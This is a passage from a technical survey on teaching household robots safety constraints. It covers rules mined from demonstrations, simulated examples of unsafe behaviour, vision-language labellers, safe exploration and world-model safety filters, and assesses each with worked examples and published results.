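In one test, a simulated robot had to go to a mug, then a coffee machine, and then a goal. From a single demonstration, the program learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the most efficient route visited them in that order anyway. In a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, and from both demonstrations the program learned the whole rule. Similarly, if the hob is on the way to the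 door, the program could not learn the order from someone turning it off in passing, but it could if they walked back from the door to turn it off.

The program also learned a drink-serving rule for a seven-joint arm from two demonstrations in virtual reality. Its first two candidates allowed the robot to grasp the cup before pressing the button on the tap, and the third got the order right. Each round took about half an hour. The program had good initial estimates of where the button, cup and customer were, so this mostly tested whether it could learn the rule's structure.

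Cho and colleagues used no templates. They kept the game between a policy and a constraint that Kim and colleagues had introduced, but made the constraint a formula. A genetic algorithm produces new formulas by swapping and changing parts of old ones, fits their thresholds, and scores each by the share of the policies' trajectories that the formula rejects. A formula scores zero if it rejects any demonstration, and long formulas lose points.

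Their results also suggest that a rule's structure is harder to learn than its thresholds. One true rule was to visit a red, a green and a blue area in that order. The learned formula had all three distance thresholds within 0.001 of the true values but combined the conditions differently, and 18.5% of the trajectories that satisfied it broke the true rule. For another rule in the same environment, the learned structure was nearly equivalent to the true one, and the figure was only 1.3%. When Cho and colleagues trained policies under the learned rules in new environments, violation rates were lower than for the comparison methods but still reached 63% when a gripper had to insert a peg into a tilted hole. Most of those violations were slight, and they partly blame the policy training, which treats the rule as a soft constraint.

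### Rules that EvoPlan mined from roads and sidewalks

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) mined rules from larger sets of recordings and used them to restrain policies unrelated to those recordings. Like Shah and colleagues, the team had only acceptable behaviour to learn from, so they made negative examples by distorting the recordings. Ten kinds of distortion push one or two measured quantities past their recorded range, for example by making a robot go faster or pass closer to people, and a language model adds one more distortion per recording. Each distortion shows which direction is worse, but not where the limit lies.

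A language model then proposes and edits formulas $\Phi$, and the search keeps those with the highest score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in\mathcal D^+}\big[\rho(\tau,\Phi)\big]-\lambda_-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in\mathcal D^-}\big[\max(0,\rho(\tau,\Phi))\big]-\lambda_c\,\text{complexity}(\Phi)$$

The first term rewards formulas that the real recordings $\mathcal D^+$ satisfy by a margin. The second penalises formulas that the distorted recordings $\mathcal D^-$ also satisfy, and the third penalises long formulas.

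The search recovered rules from nuPlan, a collection of driving logs, that require stopping at red lights, keeping a minimum distance from and time to collision with other vehicles, and obeying speed caps that depend on the lane. It recovered 17 clauses, all "always" clauses, from SCAND, in which people steered robots along sidewalks by remote control. These include keeping at least 0.48 m from everything, at least 0.42 seconds from a collision with a pedestrian, and 0.6 m away when fewer than three people are around. The method treats the driving rules, which are mostly codified law, the same way as the sidewalk rules, which are preferences.

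The formulas could also use "eventually" and time windows, but the search rarely chose them, and the published grammar has no "until". The sidewalk rule therefore describes a region again, although one bounded by speeds and distances instead of positions. EvoPlan provides little evidence that mining can find a rule like the one about the hob.

The distorted recordings affected which clauses the search included, but hardly changed the thresholds. Varying the size of the distortions by a factor of 16 moved the thresholds by a median of 0.6%. This would be expected from the pan example, where the 0.4 m trip narrowed the range for $d$ because a parent had judged it too close. Nobody judged the distorted recordings. The language model may also have influenced the thresholds, since four of the clearance limits are exactly 0.5 m.

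The distortions also helped only modestly outside the distorted data. The search caught 46% of the hardest kind of distortion with them and none without them. But of 1,696 simulated contacts with people, the rule flagged 52% with the distortions and 48% without, and it raised false alarms in 22% and 21% of contact-free periods, respectively. It also rejected 22% of the recordings it was supposed to accept.

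### EvoPlan's rules as shields

To use the rules as a shield, the program predicts the next five steps for each possible action. If the policy's action would break the rule and a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the highest robustness. A setting can also give the policy's preference some weight in this choice. The team tested the driving rules on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, in the simulated driving benchmark Bench2Drive. They tested the sidewalk rules on two policies that navigate among simulated people, a pretrained one (PointNav) and a smaller network that imitates it.

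| Policy | Measure | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Driving | Red lights run | 13 | 3 |
| Driving | Completed routes | 32 | 30 |
| PointNav | Episodes ending in a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| PointNav | Success | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Smaller network | Episodes ending in a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
| Smaller network | Success | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The navigation results are convincing on collisions, because each figure covers 1,839 episodes and the people and goals were the same with and without the shield. The collision counts for driving are small, and they didn't change consistently with the weight on the policy's preference. Four of the six settings had 4 or 5 collisions, and the other two had 9.

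But the shield did not help the robots reach their goals. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without hitting anyone, and PointNav's success rate stayed about the same even though its collisions halved. The share of episodes that ended in neither a success nor a collision therefore rose from about 3% to 24%. That is a good tradeoff for a robot with empty hands, but less so for one that gets stuck while carrying a hot pan.

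Nukapotula and colleagues also had to adjust the shield to the policy. When the shield gave no weight to PointNav's own preference, PointNav's success rate fell by 4.3 points, apparently because the replaced actions put its memory in states unlike those seen in training. The navigation shield also used people's true positions from the simulator, which a household robot would have to estimate.

The team also ran five delivery missions with the sidewalk rules in a simulated factory, among 9 to 15 walking people. Four missions had no collisions, but in the other the robot hit someone when a dense group left it no acceptable route in time. On a physical wheeled robot in an office, a simple distance monitor, not the mined rules, triggered replanning, so those rules remain untested on hardware.

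None of the recordings used to learn the rules come from homes. The measured quantities include speed, steering and distance to pedestrians, but nothing that would have let the search find a rule about a hob or a pan. Adding such quantities would not be enough without matching distortions. When the team left out every distortion related to crowding, the rules kept only 4% of their ability to detect it. Someone would therefore have to anticipate the danger of hot pans before this method could learn a rule about them.

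## Making examples of unsafe behaviour in simulation

EvoPlan's distorted recordings showed which direction was worse, but nobody had checked whether any of them was dangerous. A program can check this in a simulator, which records every contact and every fallen object. Researchers can let a simulated robot knock over any number of bottles and keep the recordings as negative examples, which are states, actions or trajectories labelled as violating a constraint.

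### Why safe recordings are not enough

Suppose a family records a hundred safe trips with the mug, and we train a classifier on them to estimate the probability that a state is safe. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(\text{safe}\mid s)$ over the recorded states. A network that outputs 1 for every state achieves the minimum of zero, but a filter that used it would let the mug pass over the keyboard.

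The usual fix is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, as SafeQIL does, but this also rules out harmless new things such as a visitor's suitcase. If the familiarity threshold excludes 1% of the family's own safe moments, a robot that checks ten times a second will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, even on trips just like the recorded ones. The method also misses hazards that look familiar. A hot pan and a cold pan look the same to a camera, so if a recording shows a cold pan passing close to the child, the robot will treat a hot one as safe too.

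Adding negative examples to safe ones helps locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. If a mug above the keyboard is unsafe and a mug 20 centimetres to the side is safe, the boundary must lie between them. Counterfactual trajectories also provide negative examples, but only if the demonstrator was nearly optimal.

Waiting for real violations is slow as well as harmful. If coffee lands on the laptop once in 5,000 trips and the family makes four trips a day, the first example will take about three and a half years on average. In the case of the pan and the child, nobody would be willing to wait for even one real violation.

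### Careless policies in cluttered scenes

A cheap way to get violations is to put a policy that ignores hazards among things it can hit. Tabbara and colleagues did this with $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands:

1. Place the objects for a task on a simulated table, along with a book, a milk carton and a wine bottle, so that these obstacles are often in the robot's way. Name one or two of them as objects to avoid.
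2. Give $\pi_{0.5}$ only its task, such as putting a ketchup bottle in a basket, without mentioning the obstacles.
3. Run it for up to 300 steps and log the positions of the robot and all the objects.
4. Label a step as a violation if the robot, something it holds or something it pushes touches a named obstacle, or if a named obstacle has toppled.

This took about five days on one graphics processor and produced 5,000 trajectories with about 1.5 million steps. At least one violation occurs in 88.6% of them, and the robot finished its task in only 26.5%. A program applies the violation label using a definition that people chose. Under that definition, brushing against the book and knocking over the wine count equally as violations.

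The labels also mark only the harm itself, whereas a safety filter has to act earlier. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter on separate simulated tasks, in which the simulator supplied a number $h(s)$ at every step: the distance to the nearest forbidden object minus a margin of 2 centimetres. From this, the training estimates a value for each state,

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

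where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Suppose the arm is 6 centimetres from the bottle, so $h$ is 4, but it is moving so fast that every available action ends in contact, where $h$ is −2. Then $V$ is −2, and the filter should already treat the state as unsafe. In this way, labels on collisions alone are enough to learn the backward reachable tube.

The resulting filter was unreliable. When it relied on camera images, it lowered the share of trips with a collision from 76% to 46% on a task of moving a block past obstacles, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt the robot wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did distinguish between objects. In a separate test of the block task, the robot touched an object it was allowed to touch in 74% of runs and a forbidden one in 26%.

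### Labels from vision-language models

Outside a simulator, there is no log of contacts, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could assign the labels from images. They showed 250 frames with a violation and 250 without to eleven models, and asked about a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle".

Such a labeller's usefulness would depend on how rare violations are. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe moments (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity), and that 1% of moments in a home are unsafe. Out of 10,000 moments, 100 are unsafe, and the labeller catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 safe moments (5%), so 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. On a test set where half the moments are unsafe, about 95% of its alarms would be right.

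The table shows this calculation for five of the models. The last column is the share of alarms that would be right if 1% of moments were unsafe.

| Detector | Unsafe frames caught | Safe frames passed | Correct alarms at 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 95% | 6% |
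| GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 78% | 2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% | 1% |

Four other models caught fewer than 2% of the violations because they called almost every frame safe. Showing the models ten frames in a row didn't help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 caught only 38% of the sequences that contained a violation. Part of the problem is basic perception, since even this model correctly named the object in the gripper only 74% of the time.

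By the rule from the first section, a robot should stop for an alarm that is right 15% of the time if a missed hazard is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a needless stop. That holds for the pan and the laptop, so the robot should stop. But if it checks once a second, it will stop needlessly about every 20 seconds, and the family will probably switch the detector off. When the detector raises no alarm, the chance that the moment is unsafe is still about 0.1%, roughly the limit for the hot pan when a burn is a thousand times worse than a detour. The hypothetical detector therefore raises too many false alarms for daily use and is barely good enough for the most serious hazard.

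A related problem is that the builders of a simulated data set decide how common violations are. If half the training examples are unsafe, a classifier's output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a violation is occurring. In a home where 1% of moments are unsafe, the odds are 99 times lower, and the real probability is about 8%. This correction requires an estimate of how often violations happen in that home, which a simulated set can't provide.

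### Giving every object a health score

Instead of counting contacts, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, model damage itself. Each object, and the robot, starts with a health of 100. At every step, three models calculate the mechanical, thermal and fluid damage to its parts and subtract the damage from their health, and the object's health is that of its worst part. All three have the same form:

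$$d=\Lambda\,\max(\text{load}-\text{threshold},\,0)$$

Here $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage accumulates once the load exceeds what the object tolerates. The fluid load is the number of simulated liquid particles touching the part, and the thermal load is how far the object's temperature is outside its safe range. Suppose a laptop tolerates 5 particles and loses half a point per step for each one beyond that. If 25 particles land on it and stay, it loses 10 points per step and is destroyed after ten steps, while a mug with a very high threshold loses nothing.

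The mechanical load is a weighted sum of the forces along the object's direction of acceleration, as in a knock or a drop, and the forces perpendicular to that direction, as in a squeeze. The model adds the sizes of the forces instead of taking the net force, so two fingers squeezing an egg from opposite sides damage it even though their forces cancel.

Someone has to set the thresholds and rates for every object, so here too a person decides what the label means. Balaji and colleagues think language models could take over much of this work.

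They built 21 household tasks, some of them in two simulators, which makes 32 task instances. Most tasks have a tempting shortcut that finishes the job but damages something. They used the health score for training in three ways:

- Show the score live to people who steer the simulated robot, so that they notice damage and avoid it, including damage outside the camera's view.
- Discard recordings in which any object's health falls below 95, or only those steps that lead to damage within the next eight steps.
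- Subtract the damage, multiplied by a weight, from the reward in reinforcement learning.

The first two uses both improved policies that imitate the recordings. In countertop wiping, a policy trained on all the recordings finished every time but kept every object's health above 95 in only 35% of runs. Policies trained on recordings made with the live score, or on filtered ones, completed a substantially larger share of tasks safely. The damage penalty raised the safe completion rate from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box, from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost zero to over 80% for placing a plate.

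Filtering uses the damage labels only to throw recordings away, so the resulting policy is never trained on a spill and can't recognise one. The penalty does make the policy learn from damage, but a high enough task reward can outweigh any penalty.

### Labelling every step with a monitor

If the robot lifts a jar before closing its lid, the jar loses no health unless something breaks or spills. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels violations of this kind with a monitor like the Safety Chip's, except that it never intervenes. At every step, the monitor reads facts such as "the jar is closed" from the simulator and records any rule the robot has broken.

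The 200 tasks include lifting jars, carrying lidded containers, stacking tableware and putting things into a drawer. The jar rule uses a weaker form of "until" that, unlike the ordinary one, allows the robot to do nothing. Every violation therefore has a definite first step, and the monitor stays in its violation state from then on. If someone trained a classifier on these labels, the useful moment would be when the label changes, since later steps may be harmless in themselves.

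Peng and colleagues excluded violations from their training data. A motion planner or a person steering the simulated arm produces trajectories, the monitor labels them, and the program discards any that fail the task or break a rule. All 8,000 released demonstrations, 40 for each task, are therefore safe.

Fine-tuning on these demonstrations raised the rate of safe task completion from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model. But the overall violation rate rose for two of the three models tested both before and after, from 17% to 24% for $\pi_0$ and from 17% to 37% for SmolVLA. Before training, the models often touched nothing, which counts as safe. After training, they made many more attempts but broke a rule in a smaller share of them. $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, touched a relevant object in 41% of runs before training and broke a rule in 54% of those, for an overall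 violation rate of 22%. After training, it touched one in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, for an overall rate of 18%.

When Peng and colleagues increased the number of safe demonstrations per task from 8 to 40 for the drawer tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ still almost never finished safely. They suggest that such tasks may need trajectories that include near-failures and recoveries. This is a plausible conjecture, but none of their models were trained on such data.

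### Failures from a world model

A simulated kitchen takes work to build, and its physics is only approximate. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action, often as a video. In principle, it can simulate a spill in any photographed scene.

However, world models tend to predict success. In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 trajectories in which a robot arm failed at a task, then gave a world model the first images and the actions. The model's randomly sampled videos were often too optimistic and showed only 54% of the failures. Random sampling would miss some failures even if the model were unbiased. If the model gives a spill a 5% probability, ten random samples will contain no spill about 60% of the time.

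Seo and colleagues make the model look for the failure. Many video models start from random noise and refine it step by step, and for a given scene and sequence of actions, the starting noise determines the whole video. Their method, StressDream, adjusts the noise $\epsilon$:

1. Describe the unwanted event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill".
2. Generate a video from random noise.
3. Ask a vision-language model whether the video shows the event, and compute how the answer would change if the video changed slightly.
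4. Move the noise in the direction that makes "yes" more likely, and repeat. The team used ten rounds for the robot arm.

In symbols, each round applies

$$\epsilon\leftarrow\epsilon+\eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\Big[\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})+C(\epsilon)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The term $C$ keeps the noise looking like ordinary random noise, because otherwise the model may produce impossible videos. For the arm, the noise consists of 57,600 random numbers, and the length of such a vector is almost always close to $\sqrt{57{,}600}=240$. $C$ penalises noise of a different length, as well as noise with regular patterns.

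With this steering, the videos showed 94% of the failures. All 100 trajectories had failed, so this test couldn't show how often the method predicts a failure that wouldn't happen. In a test with a simulated car whose true dynamics were known, the method found most of the possible failures and rarely reported impossible ones, but without $C$ it raised many false alarms. In the arm's world model, the method could make beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one.

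A demonstration can succeed by luck, for instance when someone drops an open bag from high above the table and nothing falls out. For each task, Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations, steered the world model towards failure on each one, and gave the demonstration a tenth of the normal weight if the resulting video showed the task failing. Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on the weighted demonstrations gave a success rate of 71%, compared with 39% when all demonstrations had equal weight.

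Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, start from failures that have really happened and move them to other scenes:

1. Fine-tune a world model on recordings of both successful and failed runs.
2. Mark where each failure occurs in the recordings, using vision-capable language models and human review.
3. Take the robot's motion during a failure and insert it at the matching point of a successful recording of another scene.
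4. Let the world model generate the video that follows from this motion.
5. Label the video by what it shows, whatever the original failure was, and remove unreliable ones.

The fifth step is necessary because the same motion can turn out differently elsewhere. Santhosh and colleagues studied an industrial task in which a two-armed robot handles reels of parts. They paired each of 27 failures with two successful recordings and generated two videos from each pair, 108 in total. They selected 75 failure clips from these, and 6 of the 75 showed a different failure from the one intended.

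They then trained a failure detector on 66 real recordings, once with these clips and once without, and tested both versions on real recordings from a separate session. Adding the clips raised the number of failures caught from 28 to 33 out of 36, and reduced the number of clean runs with a false alarm from 5 to 0 out of 41. The result is encouraging, but the test was small. The two versions also differed in the number of training steps and the selection of safe examples, and the team corrected some test labels after inspecting false alarms. In a second experiment with three tabletop tasks and two detector sizes, accuracy was higher with the clips in five of six cases and the same in the other.

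These failures are missed grasps, slips and drops. The method needs a recorded failure to copy, so it can make more examples of dropped reels but could not generate a first example of a burn.

### Hazards that the simulators leave out

Most of the hazards in these data sets involve things falling, colliding or spilling. OopsieVerse includes heat, but only in OmniGibson, one of its two simulators, because the other doesn't track temperature or liquids in the required way. OmniGibson gives each object a single temperature, so a simulated pan's handle is as hot as its base, and a robot trained on it can't learn that the handle is safer to hold.

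People are largely missing from these simulations. OopsieVerse assigns health to objects and to the robot. A researcher could add a child as another object with a low temperature limit, but the child would lose health only after heating up. Swinging the pan past the child's face would not count as damage, although the family wants to prevent exactly that. Near misses matter for the laptop too, and carrying a mug over the keyboard without spilling would not count as damage either.

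The monitor in ManiGuard can represent a near miss if someone writes a rule about distance, but it only covers the rules people thought of. As Peng and colleagues point out, a "safe" label means only that the robot broke none of the encoded rules. World models have a similar limit. When Seo and colleagues steered a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, it couldn't produce one.

### Tests on physical robots

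Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation, which pauses while the filter computes. The filter took about 220 milliseconds to choose a replacement action close to the original, but the robot's control loop allows only 50. Executing the filter's own safe action directly takes about 43 milliseconds but somewhat reduces task performance.

Balaji and colleagues moved their policies to a physical Franka arm for two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water near a laptop. In 20 trials, the policy trained on filtered recordings behaved unsafely 3 times, and the comparison policy 15 times. Both finished the task about equally often. This is the clearest evidence here that simulated damage labels can make a real robot safer, but it comes from only two tasks, and the policies were given the objects' positions instead of having to detect them. The comparison policy was also trained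 only on recordings made without the live health score, so the difference may not come from the filtering alone.

Peng and colleagues compared simulated and physical violation rates by running three policies on matched tasks, with 30 runs in simulation and 30 on a physical Franka arm for each of twelve combinations of policy and setting. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. The same kinds of accident happened on the real arm, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, but their frequency in simulation was a poor predictor of their frequency in reality. This may be partly because the scenes were only approximately matched, and partly because an operator judged the physical runs while the monitor judged the simulated ones. Simulated violations can therefore give a robot examples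 of accidents, but a family can't use them to estimate how often its own robot will have one.

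## Learning what is dangerous while the robot explores

Accident rates in simulation are a poor guide to accident rates in a real kitchen, so the robot has to learn some of its limits in the kitchen itself. To find out how far it can push a vase before the vase topples, it has to push the vase almost that far. If it stays well short of the limit, it will refuse many harmless actions, and if it goes too far, it will break the vase. Methods for *safe exploration* use prior knowledge in place of most of the accidents the robot would otherwise have to learn from, and they differ mainly in what that knowledge is.

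### Growing a safe set

Suppose a robot has to clear a path across a shelf by pushing cans aside. The cans look the same, but some are full and some are nearly empty. Each is 20 cm tall and 10 cm wide, and the hand pushes at a height of 15 cm. A can may slide, or it may pivot on its far edge, in which case each centimetre of hand movement tilts it by about 4°. The robot can therefore safely assume that the tilt never grows by more than $L=5°$ per centimetre. If $q(x)$ is the tilt with the hand at $x$, and $d$ is the distance the hand moves, then

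$$q(x')\;\le\;q(x)+L\,d(x,x')$$

If the robot may tilt a can by at most 18°, it can move 3.6 cm from an upright start without risk of exceeding the limit. Suppose it moves 3 cm and its camera measures a tilt of only 2° because the can slid. It can then move another 3.2 cm. If the camera measures 14° instead, it can move only another 0.8 cm, and it should back off and try another can. By repeating this, the robot expands the set of positions known to be safe, starting from one that somebody already knew was safe.

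The method depends on the bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a paper on tuning robot controllers, proves that if the bound holds, every point in the growing set is safe with a chosen high probability. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the fixed bound and relies on a Gaussian process, the statistical model that also guided the choice of demonstrations. The robot tries only settings that the model predicts are very likely to be safe. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) reduces the number of measurements by sampling only near the edge of the safe set, where a new measurement might enlarge it.

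These methods become less safe when the robot doesn't end up exactly where planned. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires each state to have a low enough risk. The robot must also be able to reach the state and return to its starting set without passing through unsafe states, even when its movements are partly random. The version for continuous spaces is faster but doesn't guarantee a safe return.

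They compared the method with an earlier one that ignores this randomness, first on simulated ground robots and then on a simulated arm pushing objects like the cans above. One variant gradually lowers its safety margin when it gets stuck.

| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid, 80 trials | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
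| Ground robot, continuous movement, 425 runs | Earlier method | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | Same, with shrinking margin | 88% | 10% |
| Arm pushing objects, 55 trials | Earlier method | 36% | 51% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 82% | 4% |
| | Same, assuming more randomness | 76% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but a robot that breaks its limit in 7% of runs isn't exploring safely by household standards. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen settings of the statistical model. The margin also shrinks to as little as 1.45 standard deviations, where the robot accepts positions with up to a 7% chance, by its own model's estimate, of exceeding the limit.

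The team also had a real arm push Pringles cans filled with varying amounts of rocks and packing foam. The arm crossed the table in both arrangements tested without tilting any can too far, while a comparison robot that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

The cans suit this method because they tilt before they fall. But tilt stays at zero until the hand touches a can and then changes abruptly, so Shinde and colleagues added a term to the risk that rises as the hand approaches. The 18° limit also doesn't suit every can. One of these cans falls by itself once tilted about 27° if its centre of mass is halfway up, but at about 17° if its centre of mass is 16 cm up. In the second case, the robot would still classify the can as safe when it was already falling.

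### Learning the chance of a later failure

In many tasks, no measurable quantity rises steadily as the robot gets closer to causing harm. The robot can instead learn from earlier failures which actions tend to lead to failure. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) label an action as negative if failure is inevitable afterwards, for example if a vehicle keeps accelerating when it no longer has room to brake. They label it as positive if the robot can still recover. A network learns limits on the robot's actions from these labels, and the robot then takes the permitted action closest to the one it had chosen.

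A *safety critic* estimates a probability instead. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains one to estimate the chance of a future failure after action $a$ in state $s$. In its usual form, such a critic satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')+(1-F(s'))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the next action, and $F(s')$ is 1 if the harm has happened and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hard push leaves a vase hanging over the edge of the shelf half the time, and 40% of overhanging vases then fall. Ignoring the discount $\gamma$, the critic gives the push a risk of 20%, even if no vase ever fell during the push itself. The critic then restricts what later policies may do. In simulation this led to substantially fewer failures than earlier methods, but the paper left open how to handle states unlike those in the training data, which a robot is most likely to meet while exploring.

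*Recovery RL* (2020) uses one policy that pursues only the task reward and a second that takes over when a violation becomes likely and steers the robot back to safety. The robot learns where violations happen from data recorded before it starts on the task. Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation than methods that train one policy for both jobs, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

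In later work, failures were again more useful for estimating risk than for training the policy directly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained simulated wheeled robots on both successful trips and collisions. When they mixed the two, the robots collided in 14.8% of trips, compared with 12.3% when they trained on successful trips alone, though the difference is within the variation between runs. When they used collisions only to train the value estimate and successes to train the policy, collision rates fell and the robots reached their goals as often as before.

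### Failures inside a world model

A critic learns only about situations similar to its recorded failures. With a world model, the robot can try many more actions and see the predicted results without breaking anything. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used this for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Their filter, which later papers call LatentSafe, works as follows:

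1. Train a world model on recordings. An encoder compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*, and a second network $f$ predicts the next latent state after an action.
2. Train a classifier $l(z)$ on labelled recordings, so that it is negative for latent states in which the failure has happened and positive for others.
3. Let the world model generate many continuations, and use them to train a value $V(z)$ and a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value.
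4. While the robot works, encode the current images and predict the latent state after the action that the task policy proposes. If its value is at or below a threshold $\delta$, replace the action with the safety policy's.

The third step computes the backward reachable tube by the same kind of backward calculation that Tabbara and colleagues used in their simulator. In the version used for training,

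$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,l(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{l(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state.

The discount $\gamma$ limits how early the filter can intervene. Suppose $l$ is 1 before a spill and −1 after it, and the spill is already inevitable. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ one step before the spill, −0.62 two steps before, and slightly positive seven steps before. A robot that acts ten times a second with $\delta=0$ would therefore intervene only about 0.6 seconds before the spill. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would intervene almost 7 seconds before.

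The classifier still needs examples of failure. The world model can generate many new ways to reach a spill, but someone has to record and label spills first.

The filter also can't react to anything its latent state leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, so the filter treats them identically. When Nakamura and colleagues had a real robot pick up a bag of Skittles, it occasionally spilled one or two, which they attribute mostly to the cameras not showing where the Skittles were inside the bag. The robot failed more seriously when neither camera could see the bag's open end. The filter would have the same problem with the hot pan, which looks just like a cold one.

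### When the world model is wrong

If the world model predicts that a vase will stay upright when it would really fall, the filter's safety value is too high and it intervenes too late. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, introduces UNISafe, a filter meant to prevent this by treating states as unsafe when the world model is too uncertain about them. UNISafe measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree, so it doesn't detect mistakes they all make.

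Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the mistake directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. Compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new images. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. Set a radius large enough to cover most of the errors so far. If an error exceeds the radius, make the next radius more cautious. If not, relax it slightly.
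3. Cap the radius, so that the filter doesn't consider latent states that correspond to nothing real.
4. Search within this radius of the next predicted latent state for the lowest value $V$, and use that value to decide whether to intervene.

The filter starts with the largest radius, since it has no errors to go on yet.

In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's predictors still gave similar predictions, and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter's prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and the filter steered the car away in time.

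The main simulated test was to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model and the classifier on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Even without deliberate disturbances, LatentSafe sometimes intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a comparable success rate.

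They then deliberately made the model inaccurate by changing the length of its time steps or feeding it outdated images. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, since the task policy had never learned to continue after an intervention.

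On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. The team trained the models on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. They then replayed recorded movements in 480 runs, half of them with movements that had originally failed:

- Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented a substantial number of failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
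- When the images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

These results are good evidence for using the prediction error, but the replays couldn't show whether a robot would finish its task after an intervention.

The method also has a proven bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not on how often something breaks. With the settings of the simulated test, the bound allows errors outside the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step (10-second) episode, and it holds with 95% probability. It also assumes that new trips resemble those used for calibration, which the filter's own interventions can violate. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. It can become more cautious only after the model has made a visible error, which would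 be too late for a hazard right at the edge of a slippery patch. It also wouldn't detect the hot pan, because the prediction error doesn't reflect heat if the encoder can't represent it.

### Signals that stop short of harm

Toppling 1,286 vases to train a classifier would be unacceptable for a household robot. It is easier to collect real-world signals that occur before harm or cause almost no damage. For example, the robot can measure a *near miss* from the tilt of a can or the distance between the coffee and the rim of a mug. It can also use contact force. A gripper that closes slowly on an egg can stop at a small fraction of the force that would crack it, but someone has to know roughly what that force is.

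A failed grasp also does little harm if the object is sturdy. In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) trained a world model on unlabelled robot recordings, then a simple classifier on about 250 labelled grasps per task. Shortly before the gripper closes, the system predicts the result of the planned movement and aborts if failure is likely. In 50 live runs per task, it caught 88% of failed grasps for a cup, 100% for a box, 86% for a pencil and 76% for a towel, but it would have stopped 8% of good grasps for the cup and 25% for the box. The study didn't test what the robot should do after aborting.

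Near misses help most when they are much more common than accidents. If coffee reaches the rim on one trip in 50 and spills on one in 5,000, the robot can expect about six near misses in 300 trips and has a 94% chance of no spills. It can quickly learn which movements bring coffee to the rim, but it can't tell from the near misses alone how often coffee that reaches the rim spills.

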